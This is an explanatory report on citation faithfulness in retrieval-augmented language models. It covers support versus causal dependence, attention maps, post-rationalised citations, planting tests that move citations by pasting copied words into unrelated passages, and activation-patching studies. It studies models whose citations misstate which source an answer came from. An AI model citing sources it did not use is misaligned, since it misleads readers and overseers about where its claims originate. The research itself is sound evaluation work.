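# Citations and attention weights as evidence of which inputs a language model used

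## What does it mean to say that a model used a source?

Many products built on large language models attach citations to their answers. Researchers can also display a model's attention weights, which are numbers computed inside the network, as a heat map over the input text. Readers tend to treat both as a record of where an answer came from. Whether either one is such a record depends on what "came from" means, and the phrase can mean two different things.

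### From a question to a cited answer

Most answers with citations come from retrieval-augmented generation. A search system fetches passages from an index, the software places them in the model's input beside the question, and the model writes its answer with that text available. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name for a system that searched 21 million chunks of Wikipedia, each about 100 words long.

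In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) ask a model who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. They give it five numbered passages from a keyword search and instruct it to answer only from these passages, to end every sentence with exactly one citation, and to reply that it does not know if the passages are insufficient. The model answers that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and adds the number of the Heath Ledger article. Khan and Bhuyan call such a marker "a promise about provenance", meaning that a reader who follows it should find where the sentence came from. But the model generates the marker in the same way as the words before it, and there is no separate log of which passage mattered.

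From here on, "source" means any separable piece of the text that the model receives with the question, such as a whole passage or a single sentence.

Citations can raise people's trust in an answer even when the model never received the cited pages. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants put their own questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, others one or five. Answers with citations earned higher ratings, and five citations did no better than one. Participants hovered over a citation to see its web address in fewer than 10% of the answers that had any. The experimenters got each answer from the model first and only then searched the web for pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations, which raised trust, pointed to pages the model had not received.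 Ding and colleagues also report higher trust with randomly chosen citations, but where participants checked those, trust was no higher than with no citations.

### The other place an answer can come from

A model can state many facts with nothing in its input but the question. This knowledge is called parametric memory because it is stored in the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On a benchmark of real user questions, the system that Lewis and colleagues built answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer.

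They also found signs of both retrieval and memory within a single phrase. One version of their system weighed the documents anew for each word. When it wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, a document that mentioned the book had a high weight at "Sun", and then the weights evened out. The text generator could also complete the title from "The Sun" without the documents. Retrieval may therefore have prompted the first words, while memory was enough for the rest.

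When a model's memory and the retrieved passages agree, readers can't tell from the answer which one produced it. Pham and Tran (2026) point out in *Don't Pick a Winner* that the two disagree whenever the retrieved text is incomplete or wrong. An experimenter can also create a disagreement on purpose. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for a value, typically a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it gave the original. Across six small open-weight models, memory accounted for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, close to the rate for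 the other claims.

The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have, and it is unknown how the rates carry over to those systems. For 220 of the claims, one mid-sized model could produce the original value without any passages, yet it followed the edited passage in 191 of those cases. So the fact that a model could have answered from memory is weak evidence that it did.

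### Support and dependence

A source supports a claim if it states or implies the claim. Anyone can check this by reading, without knowing which model wrote the claim. A model's answer depends causally on a source if removing or altering the source would change the answer or its probability. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) express the contrast as two questions, "Could this source support the claim?" and "Did this source cause the claim?"

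Much of the literature uses another pair of terms, which goes back to *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023). Corroborative attribution finds texts that support an output, regardless of which model produced it. Contributive attribution finds texts that influenced a particular model's output. The paper defined contributive attribution for training data, by comparing the model with one trained without the document in question. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applied the terms to text in the input. There the comparison takes much less computation, because one can shorten the input without retraining the model.

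A passage can support an answer that doesn't depend on it, as when a model answers from memory and cites a passage that happens to agree. When a model misreads a passage and writes something false, the answer depends on the passage without being supported by it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this second case to explain why they look for causes: someone trying to find out what went wrong may find no supporting text, while a search for influence leads to the misread sentence.

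Whether an answer "would change" without a source also depends on how change is measured. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If it would have answered "at least 3,000 kilometres" without a certain document, the document contributed, because the content differs. If it would have answered "3,475,000 metres", the content would be the same and the document would not count as contributing. A measure based on probability could still count it, because the original wording might have been less likely without the document.

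How often a model relies on a passage also depends on how the passage was altered. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, the mid-sized model fell back on memory for 4.6% of claims, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. The questions and the model were the same, so these percentages describe dependence under a particular edit, not a fixed property of the model. In about a quarter of its records, their largest model gave both the false value from the passage and the original value, and objected that the passage looked wrong. These records fit neither category.

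### What makes a citation faithful

The definition that most later work on citations builds on comes from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation links a statement to a document, and it is faithful if three things hold:

- the document is among those that the system retrieved;
- the document supports the statement;
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

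The second condition on its own is citation correctness, and most evaluations test only that. The terms can confuse readers, because some earlier work uses "answer faithfulness" to mean support. Under this definition, a citation to a passage that the model misread is not faithful, because it fails the second condition, even though it correctly identifies where the claim came from.

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the definition with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model has two documents. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 is about Berlin's night-life. The model answers that the capital is Berlin and adds a citation. In the good case, it takes the answer from document 1 and cites that document.

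The model may instead have produced "Berlin" from parametric memory and then cited document 1 because the text agreed. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The citation is correct because document 1 supports the answer, but the answer did not depend on that document. Or the model may have answered from memory and cited document 2 only because the word "Berlin" appears there. That citation is unfaithful and also incorrect, because a remark about night-life does not establish which city is the capital.

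A support check catches the citation to document 2 but cannot catch the post-rationalised citation to document 1, because the text is identical to what the model writes when it really used that document. Automatic support checkers may also miss errors that a support check could in principle catch. Abbas and colleagues found such a checker no better than chance at separating claims from memory from claims that followed the passages, and they attributed this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That explanation does not quite fit their set-up. They had edited the passages so that the cited text contradicted the claims from memory, which a careful human reader could have noticed. At least part of the failure seems to lie with the checker.

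Wallat and colleagues admit that their definition is abstract, so they add two conditions that any faithful citation must meet. First, if the relevant information in the cited document changes, the model should either produce a different statement or reach the same one by another route, such as a different document or its memory. Second, adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation, provided the answer stays the same.

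The first condition is hard to apply. Suppose someone edits document 1 to name Bonn. A model that had relied on document 1 might now answer "Bonn", but it might also fall back on memory and answer "Berlin" again. Either answer is compatible with the original citation being faithful, so an unchanged answer can't show whether it was unless we can also see how the model reached that answer. The second condition is easier to test from outside, and Wallat and colleagues did so by copying words from the model's answer into other passages. Both conditions are necessary but neither is sufficient, so failing either one counts against a citation.

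Researchers disagree about how much can be learned by testing a model from the outside. Van Dort and Heuss hold that input and output alone cannot reveal faithfulness, because a model can write the same text from a document or from memory, and that one has to examine the network's internal computation. Abbas and colleagues get their labels purely from behaviour, by changing the input and running the model again. The argument about identical text rules out judging from one answer, but it is weaker against comparing several answers under controlled changes. Abbas and colleagues concede, however, that a model might use a passage and still give the same answer after the passage is edited, in which case their label would be wrong.

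### Attention weights, and explanations that convince

An attention map may seem to avoid the problem because its numbers come from the computation itself. Current language models use networks called transformers, which represent a text as a row of positions, roughly one per word, each holding a list of numbers. A component called an attention head updates a position by mixing information from that position and the ones before it. Each position's share of the mix is its attention weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 (*Contribution Weights*, 2026). For instance, when the model is about to name Germany's capital, one head might give 0.6 to the word "Berlin" in document 1 and spread the remaining 0.4 over everything else. Shading each word by its weight gives a heat map. A model has many heads working in parallel, so there are many maps for every word it writes. The original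 transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), had eight heads per attention layer.

Researchers were reading attention maps as explanations before the transformer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, drew the weights of an English-to-French translation model as a shaded grid, with English words on one side and French words on the other. The phrase "European Economic Area" reverses its word order in French, and the bright squares followed the reversal, pairing "zone" with "Area". They took the grid to show which positions "were considered more important" for each French word. Vaswani and colleagues likewise suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models".

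An attention weight measures only how much of one position went into one head's mix. Weights are appealing as evidence because they add up to one, like shares of credit, and often fall on the words a person would have picked, but they don't show what information each position held or what the rest of the network did with the result. Even in the 2014 model, the numbers stored at each English word carried information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the neighbouring words, so a bright square at "Area" did not stand for that word alone.

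Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations, a distinction that applies to both heat maps and citations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They warn that confusing the two is dangerous, giving the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the system made the prediction.

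Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system whose heat maps highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps, and their decisions would improve, even though the maps would misrepresent what the model relied on. They therefore argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be used to test its faithfulness, because people can only report whether the explanation convinces them.

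Jacovi and Goldberg describe a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered. Other researchers had already tested such claims by erasing those parts. This is a form of ablation, which means removing or blanking part of the input or network and measuring how the output changes. For the Berlin answer, one would delete document 1, run the model again and check whether "Berlin" had become less probable.

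Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass such tests on every input, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Researchers must still choose how to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxy measures with different assumptions, and their conclusions about faithfulness can vary from one task or model to another.

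## How does a model come to write a citation?

A citation can enter an answer before the model starts writing, while it writes, or after it finishes. The timing limits what the citation can show about where a claim came from. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on generating text with evidence. Of the approaches that drew on outside sources, 58% fetched passages before the model wrote and 18% looked for evidence only afterwards. In most of the others, the user supplied the documents.

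### Citations added to a finished answer

The simplest method is to let the model answer from parametric memory and then search for something to cite. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) uses a version of this as a baseline. Software splits the answer and a set of documents into sentences, then looks for the document sentences closest to each answer sentence, by shared words or by a numerical measure of similar meaning. A citation made this way cannot be faithful, because the cited text was not in the model's input and removing it would not change the answer. The same text may have been in the training data, but the search does not check that.

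*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, using a ChatGPT model from March 2023. Answers written from memory contained 38.3% of the expected facts, nearly as many as answers written with five passages in the input (40.4%). But the passages found afterwards supported only 26.7% of the sentences, compared with 73.6% when the model saw the passages and cited them itself. The search returned one passage per sentence, which may have been too little for sentences that combined several facts.

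Other systems give the model the passages, have it write an answer without citations, and then match citations to the finished text. In *MegaMem* (2026), a retrieval system for very large collections of text, a separate module receives the answer and the retrieved passages and returns the documents that support the answer's claims. When the developers switched the module off, the answers were just as good, but the average number of reported documents rose from 2.31 to 5.00. The developers write that the module can remove "unsupported or unused sources". Because it sees only the answer and the passages, it can detect missing support but cannot tell whether the model used a source.

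Wallat and colleagues call both methods unfaithful by design, since neither citation reflects how the model arrived at the answer. This is a little too strong for matching among passages that the model received, because the answer may well have depended on the passage that the matcher picks. However, the match gives no information about whether it did. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes another group of methods that also start from a finished answer but trace its sources through the model's hidden states or attention patterns. These methods at least use evidence from the computation, so their value depends on how well those signals track influence.

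### Markers written along with the answer

In the Joker example, the model wrote the answer and the citation in one pass. Gao and colleagues got the same behaviour by numbering the passages, telling the model to cite them and showing it two worked examples. Developers can also train a model to do this.

A language model writes from left to right, and the citation marker usually comes after the claim. By then the claim is part of the text from which the model predicts what comes next, so the model can choose the marker by comparing the claim with the passages, much as a separate matching program would. So a marker written during the answer may not record what the model used to write the claim. For this reason, Wallat and colleagues say that such a citation may be faithful but is not guaranteed to be.

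### Evidence chosen before the answer

Some systems reverse the order and choose the evidence before writing. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, split the work into three steps:

1. The model copies relevant stretches of text from the documents word for word. Software looks each one up in the originals and discards any that it cannot find.
2. The model groups these stretches into clusters, one for each planned sentence.
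3. The model writes one sentence at a time. Sentence *s*ᵢ₊₁ is meant to maximise *p*(*s*ᵢ₊₁ | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ₊₁), its probability given the earlier sentences and its own cluster *C*ᵢ₊₁. The cluster then serves as the citation.

Besides the cluster and the earlier sentences that appear in the formula, the prompt contains the documents up to the last selected passage, with the selected parts marked. Other text in the documents can therefore influence the sentence, and so can parametric memory. In long answers to questions, an automatic check found that the selected text supported 78.7% of sentences, compared with 49.8% when the model cited as it wrote. In summaries of several documents, citing while writing scored higher, at 88.7% compared with 79.5% for selecting first, although its citations pointed to much longer texts. In both tasks, about a fifth of the sentences written from selected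 text failed the check.

*Attributable by Construction* (2026) closes one of these gaps by showing the writing model only the selected claims. A second program then checks whether the cited text supports each sentence and each fact in it, and the system repairs or drops whatever fails. This catches added details that the cited text lacks, but a detail the model recalled from memory would pass if the cited text also contained it.

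The selection step can also reintroduce the original problem. In *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), an entry in a retrieval evaluation, a model extracts claims of at most 22 words and lists the passages that contain each one. A later prompt turns each claim into a sentence that may cite only those passages. But the model wrote the claim and its list of passages together, so the list doesn't guarantee that the claim came from those passages. Copying text word for word, as Slobodkin and colleagues' system does, gives a firmer link. Writing from selected evidence alone comes closest to guaranteeing that a claim depends on the cited passages, because it removes the other possible sources except what the model learned in training.

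### How researchers score citations

The usual citation scores rely on an entailment classifier, a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. Gao and colleagues defined two scores that later work has widely reused. A sentence's citation recall is 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, imply it, and 0 otherwise. A citation's precision is 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation counts as irrelevant if its passage does not imply the sentence by itself and the other cited passages together do.

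Suppose the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" cites document 1, which states this, and document 2, which is about night-life. Together the documents imply the sentence, so recall is 1. Document 1 implies the sentence on its own, so its citation scores 1. The citation to document 2 scores 0 because document 2 does not imply the sentence alone and document 1 is enough without it. The calculation resembles an ablation, but Gao and colleagues remove the passage from the input of the classifier, not of the model that wrote the answer.

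A perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the answer depended on the cited sources, and neither does any other check of support. Developers can also raise the score without changing how the model writes. Gao and colleagues had their model write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best citation recall, which raised recall from 73.6% to 84.8%.

Some benchmarks deliberately reward a citation whether or not the model needed the source. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, require models to cite the relevant documents even when the information is already in parametric memory, so that readers can verify the answer. They compare citations with a known list of evidence instead of using entailment classifiers, whose accuracy can fall to about 50% in complex cases. When GPT-5.2 answered correctly, it cited 100% of the evidence if a single document stated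 the answer, and 87.0% if the answer required a chain of facts across documents. These are good results for verification, but they don't measure how much the model relied on memory.

The same gap affects advice about which method to use. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with citing afterwards on four datasets, mostly using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. On a fact-checking dataset, citing while writing reached 94% correctness but covered only 27% of the expected citations, while citing afterwards reached 75% correctness and covered 74%. They recommend citing afterwards as the first choice in high-stakes settings such as medicine and law. This is reasonable if the aim is to give readers more sources to check, but none of their metrics measures whether the answer depended on the cited sources, and neither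 does any of the seven dimensions into which Schreieder and colleagues sort 300 evaluation metrics.

Citation recall is also the standard measure for "deep research" systems, in which several models search the web and pass notes to one another before one of them assembles a report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, trace errors in such reports back through the chain of models. In one system, 84.7% of the errors in the final report arose at the model that coordinates the work and assembles the text. They label an error "uncited input reliance" when a sentence follows from everything the model received but not from the cited parts alone. This label again comes from comparing texts, so despite its name it doesn't establish which inputs the model depended on. Their work also shows that the model that writes the final citation may have read only another model's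 notes on the source.

### What providers promise

The four providers discussed here mostly promise that a citation points to a source and that the source supports the claim. None of them promises that the claim would have been different without that source.

Anthropic's *Citations*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes a system that splits documents into sentences. The model writes its citations in a standard format, and software converts them into locations and extracts the quoted text from the document. Anthropic describes the results as the exact passages that support each claim. In a May 2026 version of the page, Anthropic wrote that citations "are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The November version omits that sentence and includes a warning to developers who extract data that a field may come back without a citation. Valid pointers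 rule out invented documents, and extraction by software rules out misquotation, but an accurate quotation can still be irrelevant to the claim.

OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* is a guide for developers who build their own citation systems. The developer gives each source an identifier, the model writes that identifier inside a special marker, and the developer's code turns it into a link. OpenAI suggests telling the model to cite only sources that directly support the text and never to invent identifiers. One of its sample prompts also tells the model to cite any results it uses, but the sample code checks only whether an identifier has the right form. Google describes Gemini's answers as "grounded in the search results", which suggests that the answers depend on those results, but the data it supplies only link parts of the answer to web pages.

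Cohere comes closest to promising that an answer depends on the sources it cites. Its *RAG Citations* describes two modes. In the default "accurate" mode, the model completes its answer and then supplies the citations. In "fast" mode, it writes them inline, and Cohere tells developers that they will see citations "at the exact moment the model uses" a piece of context. Taken literally, this is a claim about the model's internal computation. Cohere offers no test of it, and developers can observe only that a marker followed certain words. When Wallat and colleagues copied an earlier Cohere model's own words into documents, they found that its citations often moved to those documents.

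### Inside one model

Van Dort and Heuss looked for the computation that produces citation markers when a model writes them itself. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, using activation patching. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs that lead to different behaviour, copies selected activations from one run into the other, and lets the computation continue. If the behaviour changes, the part of the network that produced those activations has a causal influence on it.

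The paired inputs came from short factual questions. In one run, the document contained the answer, as in "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" for a question about Uganda's capital. In the other, the document was an irrelevant sentence with the same structure, so that the two inputs lined up word by word. The instructions in both runs were to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

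After the answer, the model could either open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss took the model's raw score for the bracket, called a logit, and subtracted the logit for the full stop. They then expressed the effect of each patch as a fraction:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

The terms are the differences between the two logits in the patched run, the run with the irrelevant document, and the run with the relevant document. If the difference is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one, a patch that raises it from −4 to −2 scores 2/8, or 0.25. A score of 1 would mean that the patch fully restored the preference for citing. Because the measure compares only two tokens, it cannot always distinguish a component that promotes the citation from one that suppresses the full stop.

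The patches suggest that, early in the network, the model registers that the same name, here "Uganda", occurs in both the document and the question, and uses this match as a cue for citing. The question is worded identically in both runs, yet replacing the activations at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citing behaviour. Those activations therefore seem to encode that the name has already appeared in the document. However, the design of the experiment favours this finding. The irrelevant documents were about other things, so matching names was enough to tell the two cases apart. A document that mentioned Uganda without naming its capital would have been a harder test of whether the model checks anything more.

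No single component determines whether the model cites. Attention head 8 in layer 15 seemed critical, because corrupting its output removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour. But restoring a single head in the run with the irrelevant document typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that several conditions must hold together before the model cites, which makes citing easy to disrupt and hard to induce. They analysed only examples that shared one sentence template and in which the two runs clearly favoured opposite tokens, so their results provide little evidence about less clear-cut cases.

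They also tried to control citation by scaling the outputs of the components they had found. Multiplying the outputs by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying them by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. Across the full set of questions, stronger outputs produced more correct citations but also slightly more unwanted ones. The components seem to have more effect on how readily the model cites than on how well it distinguishes cases that need a citation from cases that don't.

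The same adjustment did little for questions that required several documents. On 6,808 such questions, the share of answers that cited exactly the required documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. With a stronger setting, the number of answers that were both correct and correctly cited rose from 4 to 124. The counts missed some citations in other formats, such as "from Document 1", but the results are still very low. Choosing among several documents may involve parts of the network that the single-document prompts did not reveal.

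Van Dort and Heuss found that activations at the position where the model writes the answer, such as "Kampala", contributed to the citing decision in the later layers but were not among the most decisive influences. This finding bears most directly on faithfulness, since one would expect those activations to be central if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from there. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the citation can come from a separate shortcut that runs in parallel with producing the answer.

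They did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they could not test how far the two processes overlap. Even if the processes were completely separate, the citations could still be faithful. For example, the model could copy "Kampala" from the document but cite the document only because "Uganda" appears in it. That citation would be faithful under Wallat and colleagues' definition, because the answer did depend on the document. But it would be poor evidence of that dependence, because the model would have added the same citation if it had recalled "Kampala" from training.

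## How often does a citation follow copied words rather than the source that was used?

If a model places its citations largely by matching words, as van Dort and Heuss suggest for one small model, then moving the words should move the citation. Researchers can check this with the planting test, which doesn't require looking inside the network. They copy a few words from the model's answer into a passage it did not cite, ask the question again, and see whether the citation moves there. The test's best-known result, 57%, measures something narrower than the share of citations that are unfaithful, which is how later work has quoted it.

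### Four words and a cartoon

The Joker question from the start of the report comes from a planting test. The Heath Ledger article that the model cited was passage 1, which states that Ledger played the part in the 2008 film. Passage 4 was a plot summary of "Christmas with the Joker", an episode of a Batman cartoon, and it mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan then did the following:

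1. They copied four words, "Heath Ledger plays the", from the model's sentence.
2. They pasted these words at the end of passage 4 and left everything else in the input as it was.
3. They ran the same model again with the same instructions and checked which passage it now cited for that sentence.

The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, even though passage 1, which it had cited first, was still in the input and still supported the claim. Khan and Bhuyan reason that matching strings of words would explain this switch but reading for meaning would not, because the doctored passage has nothing in common with the claim except the pasted words.

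### The first experiment

Wallat and colleagues devised the test and posted their first results in December 2024. They added an important check in the published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025). They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved passages. The 1,444 questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the model received five passages with each question.

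Command R+ followed a fixed sequence in which it predicted which passages were relevant, predicted which ones it should cite, wrote an answer without citations, and then wrote the answer again with citations. It had therefore already written a complete answer before it added any citations. Even before any planting, the model often left out passages it had picked for citing. It cited all of them in 820 answers but only some of them in 522.

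Command R+ marks the exact words each citation covers, and these stretches are short, with a median of four tokens (words or pieces of words). When a user asks who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, for example, the cited statement is just "Carl Weathers". Wallat and colleagues pasted that name into a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, interrupting a sentence from the speech. The model gave the same answer and cited the same two passages as before, but it also cited the Nixon passage.

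They repeated this with three kinds of host passage: passages from unrelated questions, like the Nixon passage; passages the model had predicted to be relevant but had not cited; and passages it had cited for a different statement in the same answer.

| Host passage | Doctored cases | Model repeated the statement | Model cited the host passage | Share of repeats | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
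| Unrelated to the question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

The published rates of 12%, 57% and 55% leave out every case in which the new answer no longer contained the old statement. Wallat and colleagues had a sensible reason to drop these cases, since the citations of two different statements can't be compared, but this removed between 30% and 37% of the cases. The last column includes them and counts each one as a case in which the citation did not move, which probably makes those rates too low.

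### What the 57% counts

The experiment counted how often Command R+ newly cited a passage after researchers had altered it to attract a citation. On ordinary passages, the model produced about five citations per answer, but the experiment did not check whether those were faithful. The 57% result therefore doesn't show that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

The 57% figure is also the highest of three, and it comes from a condition that fits the underlying argument less well than the condition with the lowest figure. Wallat and colleagues had proposed that adding irrelevant documents should not change a faithful citation. Only the unrelated passages are clearly irrelevant. In the 57% condition, the model itself had judged the host passages relevant, and some of them may have nearly supported the claim before any words were added.

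The misreading begins in the paper's own abstract, which has "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", while the conclusion has the more accurate 57% "of such insertions". In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis on the limits of AI systems, Guo (2026) extends the broader version to the whole field, presenting as a critical finding that up to 57% of citations "in current attributed RAG systems" are post-rationalised, with answers that came from parametric memory. The original result covers only one model, one set of questions and one kind of doctored passage.

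Abbas and colleagues object that the upper end of the range comes from a condition designed to elicit the behaviour, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. The 12% has the same problem, because those passages were also doctored.

### The control without planted words

A raw count has another weakness. The model might have cited the doctored passage even without the pasted words, and then the planting would get credit for a citation that it did not cause. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran or derived a control for each condition, with the same passages but no planted words, and subtracted:

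attributable rate = P(cites host passage | words planted) − P(cites host passage | no words planted)

On Natural Questions, for instance, the main model cited the host passage in 52 of 371 cases when it contained the copied words and in none of the same 371 when it didn't. The citation rate attributable to the words is therefore 14.0 percentage points.

That zero follows from the design. In their main condition, Khan and Bhuyan chose as the host a passage that the model received but did not cite for the claim. Removing the four words restores the original input exactly. Because the model always takes its most probable next word, it then gives the original answer, which did not cite the host for that claim. They checked the 10,720 records to which this reasoning applies and found six exceptions, all from answers that contained the same sentence twice.

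The control rate can also be 100%. This happens when the experimenter plants the words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence, and counts a citation to that passage anywhere in the new answer. Without the planted words, the model cites the passage every time, because the experimenter chose a passage it already cited. With them, the model cited it in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset. Subtracting the control gives negative rates, from −10.4 to −21.1 points, because changing the input sometimes removed an existing citation. Someone who saw only the 79% to 90% figures might mistake them for evidence of widespread post-rationalisation.

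Counting only citations attached to the matching sentence avoids this problem and gives attributable rates of 10.6 to 19.7 points. Wallat and colleagues also looked at citations for the particular statement they had copied, so the 100% control does not undermine their 55% figure.

Experimenters who test unrelated passages swap in a foreign passage and add words to it at the same time, so they need to measure how often models cite the passage without those words. Khan and Bhuyan ran this control and found that the models cited the foreign passage in 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%. Wallat and colleagues did not run it, but the low rate makes it unlikely that most of the citations in their 12% would have appeared without the added words.

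### Four datasets and three search agents

Khan and Bhuyan mainly tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it about 500 questions from each of four datasets, with five passages per question. Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses text from the web. QAMPARI's questions have many answers.

They also asked whether training a model to find correct answers improves its citations. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are search agents, models that issue their own search queries while working on a question. Their developers trained all three from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The reward came mainly from comparing the final answer with a reference answer, and no part of it depended on whether a citation pointed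 to the passage the model used to write the sentence.

The table gives the attributable rate, in percent, for words planted in a passage that the model had received but not cited.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

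For the base model, the 95% confidence intervals are above zero on all four datasets, running from 10.4% to 17.8% on Natural Questions and from 1.8% to 3.9% on RAGTruth. Every model has a low rate on RAGTruth. Its passages come from a different kind of text and its answers are longer, and Khan and Bhuyan cannot tell which difference explains the low rates. Either way, a model's rate depends on the dataset.

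None of the agents did reliably better than the base model. Search-R1 and ReSearch scored higher than it on some datasets and lower on others, but all these differences could be due to chance. R-Search scored lower on all four datasets, but only its 3.0-point gap on RAGTruth was statistically significant.

Khan and Bhuyan calculate that their study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points, so this null result doesn't exclude smaller effects. On Natural Questions and HAGRID, a 7-point drop would have cut the base model's rate roughly in half. On RAGTruth, the base rate was only 2.9%, so a drop that large was impossible. The study therefore makes it unlikely that the training halved the rate on the two datasets where citations moved most often, but it could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter. Khan and Bhuyan's remark that rewarding correct answers "buys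 nothing in citation faithfulness" is stronger than their data support.

The comparison also tested the agents outside the setting they were trained for. Khan and Bhuyan switched off searching and supplied fixed passages so that every model had the same evidence, and they required a citation format that the agents had not practised. Search-R1 replied that it did not know on 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the rates being compared come from different selections of questions. And because the agents had further training and the base model did not, the study cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of further training in general.

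### Comparing the two studies

Both studies used Natural Questions, but they differ in almost everything else that could affect the rate. The gap between 57% and 14.0% therefore doesn't show that the larger model is four times as prone to follow copied words.

| | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Command R+, 104 billion parameters, specialised in cited answers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 7 billion parameters, general-purpose |
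| Copied words | The statement that the model had marked as cited, often a bare name | The four consecutive words with the most letters |
| Citations allowed | Several per statement | Exactly one per sentence |
| "Relevant but uncited" | The model had predicted that the passage was relevant | The search had returned the passage |
| Changed answers | Excluded | Kept in the total |

Khan and Bhuyan chose the four-word rule because Qwen does not mark which words a citation covers. They matched each sentence from the old run to the sentence in the new run that shared the most words with it, and required a minimum overlap. They did not discard cases after planting. They point out that the copied words recur in 60% to 74% of answers even without planting, so recurrence does not show that the planting had an effect. Wallat and colleagues had used recurrence for a different purpose, to make sure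 that they were comparing citations for the same statement.

Khan and Bhuyan discarded some cases before planting. On Natural Questions, they dropped 149 of 499 questions because the base model declined to answer them, and another 35 because the answers broke the rule of one citation per sentence. The remaining sample contains only questions that the model answered in the required form.

On Natural Questions, the two studies report similar rates when the host passages are unrelated, 12% for Command R+ and 10.8% for Qwen. The rates differ much more when the host passages are relevant but uncited, at 57% for Command R+ and 14.0% for Qwen. If changed answers are kept in both studies, the Command R+ rates fall to 9% and 39%, and the Qwen rates stay the same. Excluding changed answers therefore explains part of the larger gap, but not most of it.

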